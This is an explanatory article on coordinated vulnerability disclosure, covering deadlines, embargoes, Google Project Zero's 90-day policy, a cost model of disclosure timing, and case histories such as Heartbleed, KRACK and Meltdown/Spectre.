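# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure timelines in the age of AI bug-finding

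## How a software flaw is reported, fixed and made public

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the custom of reporting security flaws in software privately to those who can fix them, and publishing the details once a fix exists or a set time has passed. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can exploit. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guide with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. Most vulnerabilities begin as ordinary programming mistakes. Hobbyists, academics and security companies find them, and since about 2024 AI models have too.

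Coordinated disclosure exists because a description detailed enough to fix a flaw is often detailed enough to exploit it. Some people have to learn of the flaw before others, and someone has to decide when to make it public. Since 2000, the usual practice has been to wait a fixed number of days, most commonly 90 today.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Suppose browsers, phones and web servers all include a small open-source library that reads image files. One person maintains it without pay. Each image file begins with a number giving the length of the data that follows, and the library copies that many bytes into memory without checking that they fit. A file with a false length overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who built such a file carefully enough could make the program run instructions of their choosing.

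A researcher discovers this flaw by feeding the library malformed files until it crashes, and she keeps the file that crashed it. That file is a proof of concept, an input or short program that shows the flaw is real. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. The work needed to turn a proof of concept into an exploit varies, but Google Project Zero (2019), a team of vulnerability researchers at Google, says almost all of its proofs of concept need substantial further work before anyone could use them in an attack. At this stage, attackers know of the flaw only if they have found it independently. If they are also using it, the flaw is a zero-day as Google defines the term, meaning that it was previously unknown, is unpatched and is under active attack. Many researchers use "zero-day" more loosely, for any flaw the maintainer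 does not yet know about.

On day 0 she writes privately to the maintainer, attaches the crashing file and says she will publish the details in 90 days. Often no one else takes part. If the maintainer does not answer, or if dozens of companies have the same flaw in their products, she can turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that finds the right people and passes information between them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long done this work. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the coordinator from the finder, the reporter, the vendor (here, the maintainer) and the deployer, who has to install the fix, though one party often has several of these roles. At this stage, attackers learn nothing from the process unless someone's private messages leak.

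The maintainer replies on day 2, in line with the two to three business days that CISA suggests, and has reproduced the crash by day 9. The maintainer then judges how severe the flaw is, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a score from 0 to 10 that combines the possible technical damage with how easily someone could exploit the flaw. The maintainer also requests a CVE ID, an identifier that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Approved organisations assign these identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, they ideally publish the matching CVE record, the entry in the public catalogue, when the flaw first becomes public.

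The fix is one added line that compares two numbers. Writing it takes an afternoon, but checking that it does not break old image files takes until day 40. Open-source projects risk revealing the flaw at this stage, because most keep their code in a public repository, and an attacker who sees a new length check can work out what was missing. Google Project Zero considers a public patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even when it is not labelled as a security fix. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, the rulebook for two private mailing lists, contains nearly the same principle, with a few exceptions.

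So the maintainer keeps the patch out of the repository and sends it to one of those lists, linux-distros. Its members are distributors, which package other people's software and ship it to users. In August 2026 there were twenty, including Debian, Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft. All of them agree not to disclose the flaw or ship the fix until day 47. Perhaps several dozen people now know about the flaw, and a leak from any of them could reach an attacker before any user has the fix.

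On day 47 the maintainer releases the new version, the distributors ship their packages, and an advisory and the CVE record appear. The list's rules also require the researcher to post enough detail for non-members to fix their own copies. From then on, an attacker can read her description and compare the old code with the new.

Nobody in the disclosure process controls when users install a fix. Willis (2025), announcing a policy change at Project Zero, pointed out that users are safe only after they download and install the update, and that companies further down the supply chain may first have to build the fix into their own products. The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it, can be long. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which a patch for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of an enterprise's machines.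 Often nobody knows when protection begins. In the list of fixed flaws on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, the column for the first user device known to have the fix is marked "Unknown" in most rows.

On day 77 the researcher publishes her full report with the crashing file. She follows Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which allows 90 days to produce a fix and then 30 days after its release for users to install it. If the maintainer had not released a fix by day 90, she would have published that day, and attackers would have had the details while users had no fix.

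### Deadlines and embargoes

The invented case contains two periods of silence that people often confuse. The researcher sets a disclosure deadline of 90 days, threatening to publish the flaw if the fix takes longer. The distributors' seven days are an embargo, an agreement among those who know about the flaw to keep it secret.

A bug's reporter can set a disclosure deadline without the maintainer's consent. Google Project Zero, for example, states in every initial report that the bug "is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline". By contrast, CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* define an embargo as an informal agreement among participants not to publish until some future point. It is not a non-disclosure agreement and has no legal force. Participants may refuse it or leave at any time, though others might not invite them to the next case. CERT/CC also insists on an unambiguous end date and rules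 out repeated extensions that postpone publication indefinitely.

They end differently too. When a deadline passes, the finder publishes. When an embargo ends, people who had promised silence merely become free to speak, and CERT/CC is explicit that this creates no duty to publish. (The linux-distros list adds such a duty by its own rules.)

It is useful to distinguish deadlines from embargoes because they fail in different ways. If a deadline expires before a fix is ready, the finder must either expose users or back down and weaken every later deadline. An embargo fails when a participant leaks the flaw or an outsider finds it, and both CERT/CC and CISA warn that more participants make a leak more likely. Once the flaw is public, CERT/CC considers the embargo moot and wants everyone to issue whatever advice they have immediately. Google Project Zero sets a deadline for nearly every flaw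 it reports, but by default it refuses to share its reports with third parties under embargo because it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

### Publishing at once, or never

CVD is a compromise between two simpler practices, full disclosure and non-disclosure. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, often without telling the maintainer first. Its defenders argue that users deserve to know what they are exposed to and that nothing else makes companies hurry. But attackers get the details before anyone has a fix. Under non-disclosure, the finder tells only the maintainer and never publishes. This is common in private bug bounties, where a company pays for reports and the finder agrees to keep quiet. It spares the company embarrassment and gives attackers no help, but users never learn that they were at risk, and the company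 can choose not to fix the flaw.

According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), finders whose reports companies ignored or hid grew fed up and turned to full disclosure. CERT/CC similarly says in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that it publishes flaws that have no fix because, without a responsible channel, people who discover flaws often feel they have no choice but to go public to force a repair.

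CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list for discussing vulnerabilities, that from 9 October 2000 it would make reported vulnerabilities public 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits.

Disclosure deadlines vary between organisations. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company TrendAI that acquires flaws from outside researchers, once allowed 180 days and later cut this to 120, according to its *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches*. ZDI's *Disclosure Policy* does not allow a flaw to stay secret merely because the company responsible does not want to address it. Google's *Disclosure timeline for vulnerabilities under active attack* (2013) set a seven-day deadline for such flaws. Project Zero adopted a 90-day deadline after slower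 arrangements had disappointed its researchers, and most others copied it.

The meaning of "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" has changed. Google Project Zero uses the term for the older practice in which the maintainer alone chose the disclosure date, and presents its own deadline as a departure from that practice. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) first describes coordinated disclosure as reporting through an intermediary, but adds that practically all coordinated models now give the maintainer a fixed period. Today the term is usually used in this broader sense, which includes a deadline.

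### The standing periods in mid-2026

These were the rules on each body's own page in mid-2026, before the shorter periods announced that November.

| Body or case | Standing period | At the end of it | Main variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the initial report | CERT/CC publishes, fix or no fix | Earlier for active exploitation or especially serious threats; later if a standard or a core operating-system component must change |
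| Google Project Zero | 90 days to release a fix, then 30 days before details appear | Details appear on day 90 if there is no fix | 14 days' grace on request if a fix is coming; details then appear on day 120 |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days for a maintainer that responds | ZDI publishes a limited advisory with protective measures | 15 business days from first contact if nobody responds; 30, 60 or 90 days if an earlier fix was faulty |
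| linux-distros list (Openwall) | 14 days at most, under 7 preferred | The reporter must post the details publicly | Exploit code may follow up to 30 days later |
| Flaws under active attack (Google) | 7 days to issue a patch or an advisory | Google supports researchers who publish details | Project Zero allows 3 days' grace |

The linux-distros period is by far the shortest, at 14 days, because it is an embargo that normally begins late in the process. Openwall asks reporters to consider contacting the software's own developers first, and for the Linux kernel it requires them to wait for the fix before telling the list. The 14 days therefore only need to cover packaging a fix, whereas a 90-day deadline has to allow time for developing it.

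The seven-day rule is also less strict than it seems, because Google concedes that a week may be too short to update a product but considers it long enough to publish advice, such as switching off a service or restricting access to it. CERT/CC, by contrast, says only that evidence of attacks will probably shorten its schedule, without giving a number of days.

Project Zero was still using its 90-day deadline in autumn 2026. According to its public list, it sent Apple nine reports on 30 October, each with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

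### What the periods take for granted

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* gives "It depends" as its only general answer to how long to wait before making a flaw public. No formula yields 45, 90 or 120 days. But any period of weeks or months is sensible only if certain conditions hold, and the policies assume four of them.

One assumption behind the 90-day practice, according to Lbath and colleagues, is that discovery is scarce, so a second party is unlikely to find a reported flaw before the maintainer fixes it. They cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1.4% in 90 days, a risk most people would accept in return for a properly tested fix. At ten times that rate, the risk would be about 14%, and the 90-day wait would be much harder to justify.

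Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the flaw will stay secret until the agreed date. But someone else may rediscover it, or it may leak through people, mailboxes or half-hidden patches. CERT/CC calls the sense of security that an agreed date brings an illusion, because adversaries have not agreed to it. Professionals also disagree about how much a hint helps an attacker. CERT/CC advises "Don't tease", since in its experience a skilled person can find a flaw just from knowing which feature contains it. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced the name of the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and its researchers think so general a statement is of no material use to an attacker. Both could be right if a whole product takes too long to search but a single feature does not, which depends on how fast the attacker can search.

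The policies also rely on the assumption that exploits take time to build. Project Zero's 30 days for installation make sense only if most attackers cannot turn a new patch into a working attack within hours. This assumption is nearly explicit in the linux-distros rules, which let a reporter hold back exploit code for up to 30 days. Openwall suggests matching the delay to the time others would need to write such an exploit themselves.

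Finally, maintainers have to be able to keep up with the reports. CERT/CC considers 45 days to fix a single flaw "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization". Each report has its own deadline, and none of the policies in the table gives a maintainer extra time when many reports arrive at once. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed 33 open reports to Apple that had not yet reached their deadlines. Apple has a security department, but the image library in the example has one unpaid volunteer, who would have the same 90 days for 33 reports as for one.

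## Why finders set deadlines, and what deadlines have achieved

A finder who sets a disclosure deadline threatens to publish the flaw even if it has no fix by then. Finders would rather avoid this, because it alerts attackers while users can do little to protect themselves. They accept the risk because they think users are exposed for longer when the maintainer chooses the date.

### The argument for a fixed date

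The argument for deadlines starts with the harm that delay does to customers. If a company takes a year to fix a flaw, its customers suffer the break-ins, while the company keeps its engineers on work that earns money and risks only some of its reputation. For over a decade, Google's researchers let maintainers choose the date, and Google Project Zero says that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

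A threat to publish gives the company its own reasons to fix the flaw sooner, because it would bear part of the harm from a delay. If the deadline passes without a fix, publication makes attacks more likely and lets customers see how long the company has known about the flaw.

A deadline works only if the company believes the finder will publish. If no fix is ready on day 90, publishing may well hurt users, so a finder who cares about them will be tempted to allow another month. A company that expects this can ignore the deadline. Applying one rule to every report makes the threat more believable, because giving way once would weaken all the finder's later deadlines. Willis (2020), explaining a policy change at Google's Project Zero, wrote that the team applies its deadlines "without fear or favour". By July 2025 Google had extended them in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216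 days, was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

A uniform rule also protects the finder from accusations of bias. Google engineers had earlier clashed with Microsoft after publishing flaws in its products at a few days' notice. "If Google made it automatic, then it can't be accused of being vindictive," the security researcher Chester Wisniewski told TechCentral.ie. Ian McKellar later argued, in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), that Google benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors, so Project Zero's credibility depends on treating Google the same way. Project Zero's record on this is fairly good, since five of the six reports it listed as overdue on 3 November 2026 concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products.

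Google Project Zero argues that publishing a handful of flaws left unfixed at the deadline barely helps attackers. It says its reports usually describe only one of the several flaws that a full attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have built the attack without the report. This argument depends on attacks being hard to build.

### A model of the trade-off

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents the argument as a mathematical model with two players. A social planner, a body such as CERT/CC that acts in the public interest, chooses the protected period *T*, the number of days before it publishes the flaw. The maintainer knows *T* and chooses the day *τ* on which to release a patch.

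In simplified notation, three more quantities matter:

- *C(τ)* is the maintainer's cost of having a patch ready by day *τ*. It is higher for earlier dates.
- *L(τ, T)* is the users' expected loss from attacks. It grows slowly while the flaw is secret, because attackers have to find it themselves, and much faster once the flaw is public and still unpatched.
- *λ* is the fraction of the users' loss that the maintainer bears, through lost customers for example.

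The maintainer chooses the patch date *τ* that minimises *C + λL*, while the planner wants to minimise *C + L*. Because *λ* is below 1, the maintainer gives *L* less weight than the planner does, and so typically patches later than would be best for everyone together. The planner can correct this by shortening the disclosure deadline *T*, sometimes until the patch and the publication fall on the same day.

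Suppose, in an invented example, that the flaw costs users an average of $1,000 a day while it is secret and $25,000 a day once it is public and unpatched, and that the maintainer bears a tenth of this cost. Suppose also that having a patch ready by day *τ* costs $3.24 million divided by *τ*, or $90,000 for day 36 and $18,000 for day 180.

If nobody ever publishes the flaw, each day of delay costs the maintainer only $100, so the maintainer saves money by waiting until day 180 to patch. Users lose $180,000. If the finder publishes at once, each day of delay costs the maintainer $2,500, and the patch arrives in a fifth of the time, on day 36. But users lose $900,000, five times as much, because the flaw is public for all 36 days.

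With a 90-day deadline, the maintainer gains by waiting until day 90. Waiting one more day would save about $400 in development but cost $2,500, so the maintainer releases the patch on day 90 and users lose $90,000.

| Finder's policy | Day of patch | Users' loss | Maintainer's cost of patching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 36 | $900,000 | $90,000 | $990,000 |
| 20-day deadline | 36 | $420,000 | $90,000 | $510,000 |
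| 36-day deadline | 36 | $36,000 | $90,000 | $126,000 |
| 60-day deadline | 60 | $60,000 | $54,000 | $114,000 |
| 90-day deadline | 90 | $90,000 | $36,000 | $126,000 |
| Never publish | 180 | $180,000 | $18,000 | $198,000 |

The best deadline for users is 36 days, the shortest this maintainer will still meet. With a shorter deadline, users' losses rise steeply, because the patch comes no sooner and the flaw is public in the meantime. If the maintainer's costs count too, the best deadline is about 57 days. These results assume the maintainer believes the finder will publish at the deadline. A maintainer who is sure the finder will give way plans to release the patch on day 180, whatever the deadline.

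The best deadline also depends on how often attackers independently find secret flaws. Suppose they did so ten times as often, and secrecy cost users $10,000 a day. The maintainer would patch on about day 57 even without a deadline, so a 90-day deadline would have no effect, and the best deadline would fall to 36 days.

Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, perhaps by switching off a feature. Their ability to do so favours a shorter protected period, though users without a workaround can end up worse off.

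### Whether publication speeds up fixes

The model assumes that maintainers respond to publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that kept a large database of flaws. It estimated how an unpatched flaw's chance of getting a patch at any given moment changed when the flaw became public.

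Publication raised that chance nearly two and a half times. If flaws each had a 1% chance of being patched each day, half would still lack a patch after 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would still lack one after about 27 days. The study also found that open-source maintainers released patches faster than makers of closed software, and that severe flaws got patches sooner. Maintainers were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not itself published.

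Nobody decided at random which flaws to publish, so the comparison depends on adjusting for differences between published and private flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the study's data from 2001 to 2003 without such adjustments and got curves that fit poorly with the popular belief that publicity makes companies fix flaws faster. But if finders tend to keep the most severe flaws private, and companies fix severe flaws first, then privately reported flaws can appear to get fixed faster even if publicity speeds up every fix. The adjusted estimate is therefore better evidence, but it measures the effect of actual publication two decades ago, while a deadline is supposed to work in most cases through the threat of publication alone.

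### Project Zero's rule since 2014

Google Project Zero provides the longest public record of the effect of threatening to publish. *Announcing Project Zero* (Evans, 2014) presented the team as a well-staffed successor to part-time research at Google that had helped uncover Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Under its original rule, the team published a flaw's details after 90 days or once a fix was out, whichever came first.

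The first change came in February 2015, after Google had published flaws that companies were days away from fixing. Grooten (2015) mentioned one such case, involving Microsoft, in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*. In these cases, a company might have a patch ready but still be testing it or waiting for its regular release day. Google added the 14-day grace period and stopped deadlines from expiring on weekends and US public holidays. Google (2015) also reported that companies had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days. For the 73 flaws that Project Zero had reported and companies had fixed since October 2014, the figure was 95%.

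In 2020 Project Zero began to wait the full 90 days before publishing details of a flaw, even if the fix came early. Previously, if a company fixed a flaw in 20 days, the details could be published on day 20, before most users had installed the fix. The new rule gave users another 70 days to install it. Willis gave two further reasons for the change. Some companies had been "papering over the cracks", blocking the reported attack without removing its cause, and they could now use the remaining time to look for related flaws. Companies had also complained that they could not predict when a Project Zero researcher would consider a flaw fixed.

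The incentive did not work as planned. Willis (2021) saw no significant shift in how quickly companies produced patches, and companies still worried about details appearing before users had updated. So Project Zero separated the time for patching from the time for updating in its current 90+30 rule. The team had considered 60+30 days but thought such a sudden cut would be too disruptive. Willis expected to move to 84+28 days in 2022, partly because deadlines set in multiples of seven days rarely fall on a weekend, but the team kept 90+30.

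The 2025 change, under which Project Zero announces early that it has reported a flaw, was meant to shorten a different delay. The team had been studying chips and their drivers, where the chipmaker writes the fix but a phone maker has to ship it. Willis hoped that early notice would prompt phone makers to ask for the fix. He conceded that it would bring unwelcome attention to companies that ship fixes directly to users, but these were by then a minority. Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-finding agent, adopted the same trial policy. Project Zero was still running the trial in early November 2026.

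In twelve years, the team has added a grace period, delayed publishing details and announced reports earlier, but it has never shortened the 90-day deadline.

### What happened to fix times

Between 2019 and 2021 Project Zero reported 376 flaws under the 90-day rule. According to Schoen (2022), maintainers fixed 351 of them, or 93%, and declined to fix 14. Another 11 remained open, 8 of them past their deadline. Schoen's breakdown by maintainer covers 346 of the fixed flaws:

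| Maintainer | Flaws fixed | By day 90 | In the grace period | Later | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 15 | 4 | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| All, including others | 346 | 294 | 34 | 18 | 61 |

The average time vendors took to fix flaws reported by Google Project Zero fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Over its history to July 2025, the team counts 95.5% of the flaws it reported as fixed under deadline, including those fixed in the grace period.

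These figures show that large companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made companies faster, because there is no comparison with similar flaws reported without one. Project Zero also changes what it studies from year to year, and Schoen warns that this alone could change the averages. Still, fixes that took more than six months were common enough in 2014 to prompt the policy, and one company's response time on the same product improved by 40% over seven years.

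Some of the gain may have come from companies delaying work on other finders' reports. Google Project Zero understands that some companies prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. If so, a deadline works partly by moving a report up the queue, and that advantage would shrink if every finder set one.

The 2026 results look much like the earlier ones. By 3 November, Google Project Zero had listed 57 of that year's reports as resolved. These took 48 days on average, and 54 of them took 90 days or less. The average somewhat understates how long fixes take, because it leaves out 44 reports still within their deadlines and the six overdue ones.

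### Objections

Critics call 90 days arbitrary, and SecurityWeek's *Google Updates Controversial Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* noted that many organisations had similar rules with different numbers. Willis explained in 2021 that Project Zero's approach was to start with a deadline most companies could consistently meet, then reduce it gradually. This is a sensible way to set a deadline that the finder will seldom have to enforce. But it bases the deadline on how fast companies work and not on how fast attackers work, and in the worked example the best deadline depended on both.

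Another complaint is that work expands to fill the time available. In the model, a maintainer under pressure finishes on the last permitted day, and the failure of the 2020 incentive fits that prediction. But release calendars explain much of the delay. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's average of 83 days reflects its monthly update cycle. Patches for WebKit, Apple's browser engine, took an average of 12 days to appear in its public source code and another 61 to ship to users. On 26 October 2026, Apple released eight fixes together for flaws reported over a span of 16 days. If anything, this suggests shortening deadlines rather than abolishing them, because shorter deadlines would push companies to release updates more often.

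Deadlines may also produce faulty fixes. Willis acknowledged in 2020 that pressure to patch quickly could make superficial patches more common, and Project Zero now reviews proposed patches and adds any incomplete fix to the original report without granting a new deadline. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely, but that figure does not separate fixes made under a deadline from the rest, so it doesn't show whether deadlines make faulty fixes more common. In an extension of their model, Arora and colleagues found that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch.

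The objection about volunteers is harder to answer. A company can respond to a threat by moving engineers from other work, but an unpaid maintainer with a few free hours a week cannot. Suppose the maintainer in the worked example needs at least 120 days to finish the patch. With a 120-day deadline, the patch arrives on day 120 and users lose $120,000. With a 90-day deadline, the patch still arrives on day 120, but the flaw is public for the 30 days before it and users lose $840,000.

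Google Project Zero says its researchers often suggest a patch and work with the maintainer on difficult ones. Open-source projects have also done well under its deadlines. Linux averaged 25 days to fix a flaw, and in spring 2026 FreeType, a library that draws fonts, fixed four flaws in four days or less each. But Linux has many paid developers, and both projects are well known and received a few carefully checked reports. If an obscure library's only maintainer has no more time, publication on day 90 lets users switch off the affected feature or stop using the library, but somebody still has to write the fix.

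## Embargoes among many parties before 2026

Most deadlines concern one finder and one maintainer. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that disclosure between two parties was "largely a solved problem" but disclosure among many parties remained unsolved. He was testifying after a case that had involved much of the computer industry.

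When several organisations have to repair the same flaw, the first to publish a fix shows attackers what is wrong with everyone else's products. Their embargo therefore tends to last until the slowest of them is ready.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose *n* parties know about a flaw, and each has the same independent chance *p* of leaking it before the agreed date. One party keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

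1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each party independently has a 0.5% chance (*p*) of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with two parties, 5% with ten, 39% with a hundred and 99% with a thousand.

The risk also grows with time. If each party has a 0.5% risk of leaking per month, the exponent becomes the number of parties multiplied by the number of months. Ten parties keeping a secret for six months then have a 26% chance of a leak, and a hundred parties keeping one for two weeks have about a 21% chance. This is one reason Manion advises shorter embargoes for broader cases.

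Nobody knows *p* precisely. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, which suggests that *p* is usually well below 0.5%. But people have more reason to talk about a flaw in nearly every processor than about an ordinary one.

The formula also assumes that leaks are independent. If a hundred people read the same mailing list, one intruder on the list can reveal the flaw however careful the readers are, so removing ten readers would do little to reduce the risk.

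More importantly, the formula covers only insiders. Outsiders may find the flaw or infer it from changes to public code. If the chance of this is *q*, the flaw stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − *q*). With ten parties and a *q* of 30%, the chance of failure is 33%, and nearly all of it comes from outsiders, who never agreed to the embargo.

Insiders can also misjudge what outsiders know. In May 2016, Ted Unangst, a developer of the operating system OpenBSD, published several embargoed fixes too early. He had seen related fixes in public and thought the embargo was over, but only the less serious flaws had been disclosed. In *regarding embargoes*, Unangst wrote that keeping a secret is so uncomfortable that people see signs of its release where there are none.

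### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as website names, into numeric addresses. A DNS server that asked for an address accepted a reply if it carried the right identifying number, out of 65,536 possibilities. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found that an attacker could keep guessing this number quickly and so send the server's users to false sites. Servers could defend against this by also varying the port, which gave the attacker a second number to guess and multiplied the possible combinations by tens of thousands.

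The defence was old. According to FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), a DNS program called djbdns had used it since 1999, but many others adopted it only after Kaminsky's work. (FIRST is an international association of security response teams.)

In March 2008, Dan Kaminsky told a small group of DNS engineers about a flaw in the protocol, and the main software makers released patches together on 8 July. The embargo had worked until then. Kaminsky wanted to withhold the details for about another month, until his talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, but other researchers began to guess publicly. On 21 July, 13 days after the patches, a security company that knew the details posted an explanation it had already written, apparently by accident.

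Users were still better off than if Kaminsky had published in March, because anyone who had installed the patch by 21 July had its protection. Network operators outside the group had to decide whether to change a critical system urgently without knowing why. The announcement also gave skilled people patches to study and a reason to look for the flaw, which is why CERT/CC advises against teasing.

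### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could ask a server to repeat a short message, overstate its length, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the data next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys.

The Sydney Morning Herald used mailing lists and interviews to reconstruct who knew what about Heartbleed. According to bennyboy64's summary, *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, Google found the flaw by 21 March 2014 and told OpenSSL on 1 April. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently on 3 April. Solar Designer (2014), in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, pointed out that Codenomicon had registered a domain name for a Heartbleed website by 5 April. Yet Finland's national cybersecurity centre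 apparently reported the flaw to OpenSSL only a couple of hours before OpenSSL disclosed it publicly on 7 April.

OpenSSL had planned to wait until 9 April. A participant on an Openwall mailing list (2014) suspected that the second report led OpenSSL to release early, since two independent discoveries made it more likely that attackers had also found the flaw. *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also attributed the early release to the Finnish warning. OpenSSL did not know who had told the Finnish agency, so it could not tell how far knowledge of the flaw had spread.

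The order in which people heard about the vulnerability is hard to defend. According to an account by the security company Secunia in Information Security Buzz, Akamai, Facebook and CloudFlare, which all deliver web pages on a vast scale, patched their own services before publication. A CloudFlare engineer had heard from a friend, after setting up an encrypted channel and a non-disclosure agreement. Amazon, a comparable company, heard nothing. Red Hat warned SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux only hours before publication, and a message that Danen (2014) quoted on the mailing list described the warning as having "no detail".

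The Illawarra Mercury reported criticism that Google had protected itself while leaving rivals such as Yahoo exposed. Willy Susilo, a professor at the University of Wollongong, called Google "very selfish in this particular instance". Google had some reason to be cautious, because each extra company it told increased the risk of a leak. But that risk does not explain why it waited at least 11 days to tell OpenSSL, which had to publish the fix.

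Users of the large sites that patched early clearly benefited, but most other users gained little. The distributors that supplied their sites' server software had to start work on the day attackers learned of the flaw. Two more days would have helped the distributors, but after the second discovery OpenSSL could no longer assume that waiting was safe.

### KRACK, 2017

KRACK was a flaw in WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it receives a message that prompts it to install a new encryption key. An attacker within radio range could make the message arrive again, causing the device to reinstall the same key and reset the counter that keeps each packet's encryption distinct. The attacker could then decrypt some of the traffic. The fix was simply to prevent devices from installing the same key twice.

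Around 14 July 2017, Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven in Belgium, who found the flaw, wrote to the makers of products he had tested. He proposed to publish around the end of August. Their replies convinced him that the flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard and therefore in almost every manufacturer's products. He asked CERT/CC for help, and it sent out a broad notice on 28 August. By its records, those notified that day included Arch Linux, Aruba Networks and ASUS. Publication moved to 16 October.

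OpenBSD kept to the earlier date. It released a patch on 30 August without saying what it was for, 47 days before everyone else was due to publish. Stefan Sperling, an OpenBSD developer, had thought even the original six weeks too long. In a statement reproduced in isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*, he said that Vanhoef had given "an agreeing nod" to the patch. Sperling did not know who else had learned of the flaw, and assumed that such information spreads quickly among security professionals. If he was right, waiting would have left OpenBSD's users exposed to insiders.

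Vanhoef agreed that he had allowed the patch as a compromise, but he came to regret it because anyone who studied the patch could have rediscovered the flaw. Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, replied that 30 August was hardly early when the first deadline was the end of August. This is a fair defence of OpenBSD's honesty, but it does not answer the objection that OpenBSD protected its own users by putting everyone else's at risk.

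The embargo lasted until the planned date, 94 days after Vanhoef's first messages, but the secret almost leaked at the end. *KRACK attack on WPA2* (Dennin, 2017), a post on a customer forum, quoted an advance notice from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, that gave the publication date and the part of the protocol at fault.

The embargo probably helped most users, though some manufacturers missed its deadline. ASUS issued its advisory on 18 October, seven weeks after CERT/CC's notice, and Apple released its iPhone fix in iOS 11.1 at the end of the month. The flaw was also less dangerous during the delay because an attacker had to be near the victim.

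Vanhoef decided to tell OpenBSD about future flaws closer to publication. Manion said that coordinators sometimes delay telling a party whose disclosure policy does not fit the embargo, and gave KRACK as an example. But a party excluded from an embargo is not bound by it. In 2018 Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, spoke at a conference about Lazy FPU, a processor flaw that others had under embargo. Within a couple of hours Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer, had written a working exploit. OpenBSD's developers said they had discovered the flaw independently, while Percival believed that someone had leaked it to de Raadt.

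### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory. Meltdown and Spectre let one program use those traces to work out what was in another program's memory. The danger was greatest in cloud computing, where different customers' programs share a machine.

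Google Project Zero told Intel about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws in June 2017. Intel (2018) told a House of Representatives committee that notification took place in two stages. A core group first developed the defences, and Intel then gave certain computer makers and cloud companies enough information to test and install them. Project Zero extended its 90-day deadline to 9 January 2018, but the embargo lasted only 216 of the planned 222 days.

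#### Who heard too late

US-CERT and CERT/CC both learned of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws from the public announcement on 3 January. FreeBSD's developers were told in late December, and OpenBSD's received no notice. Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk. Senator Bill Nelson complained at a hearing that Intel had told customers, some of them Chinese, months before it told the government, as Bay News 9 (2018) reported. The House committee also asked why the companies had left out health care, manufacturing and energy firms, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

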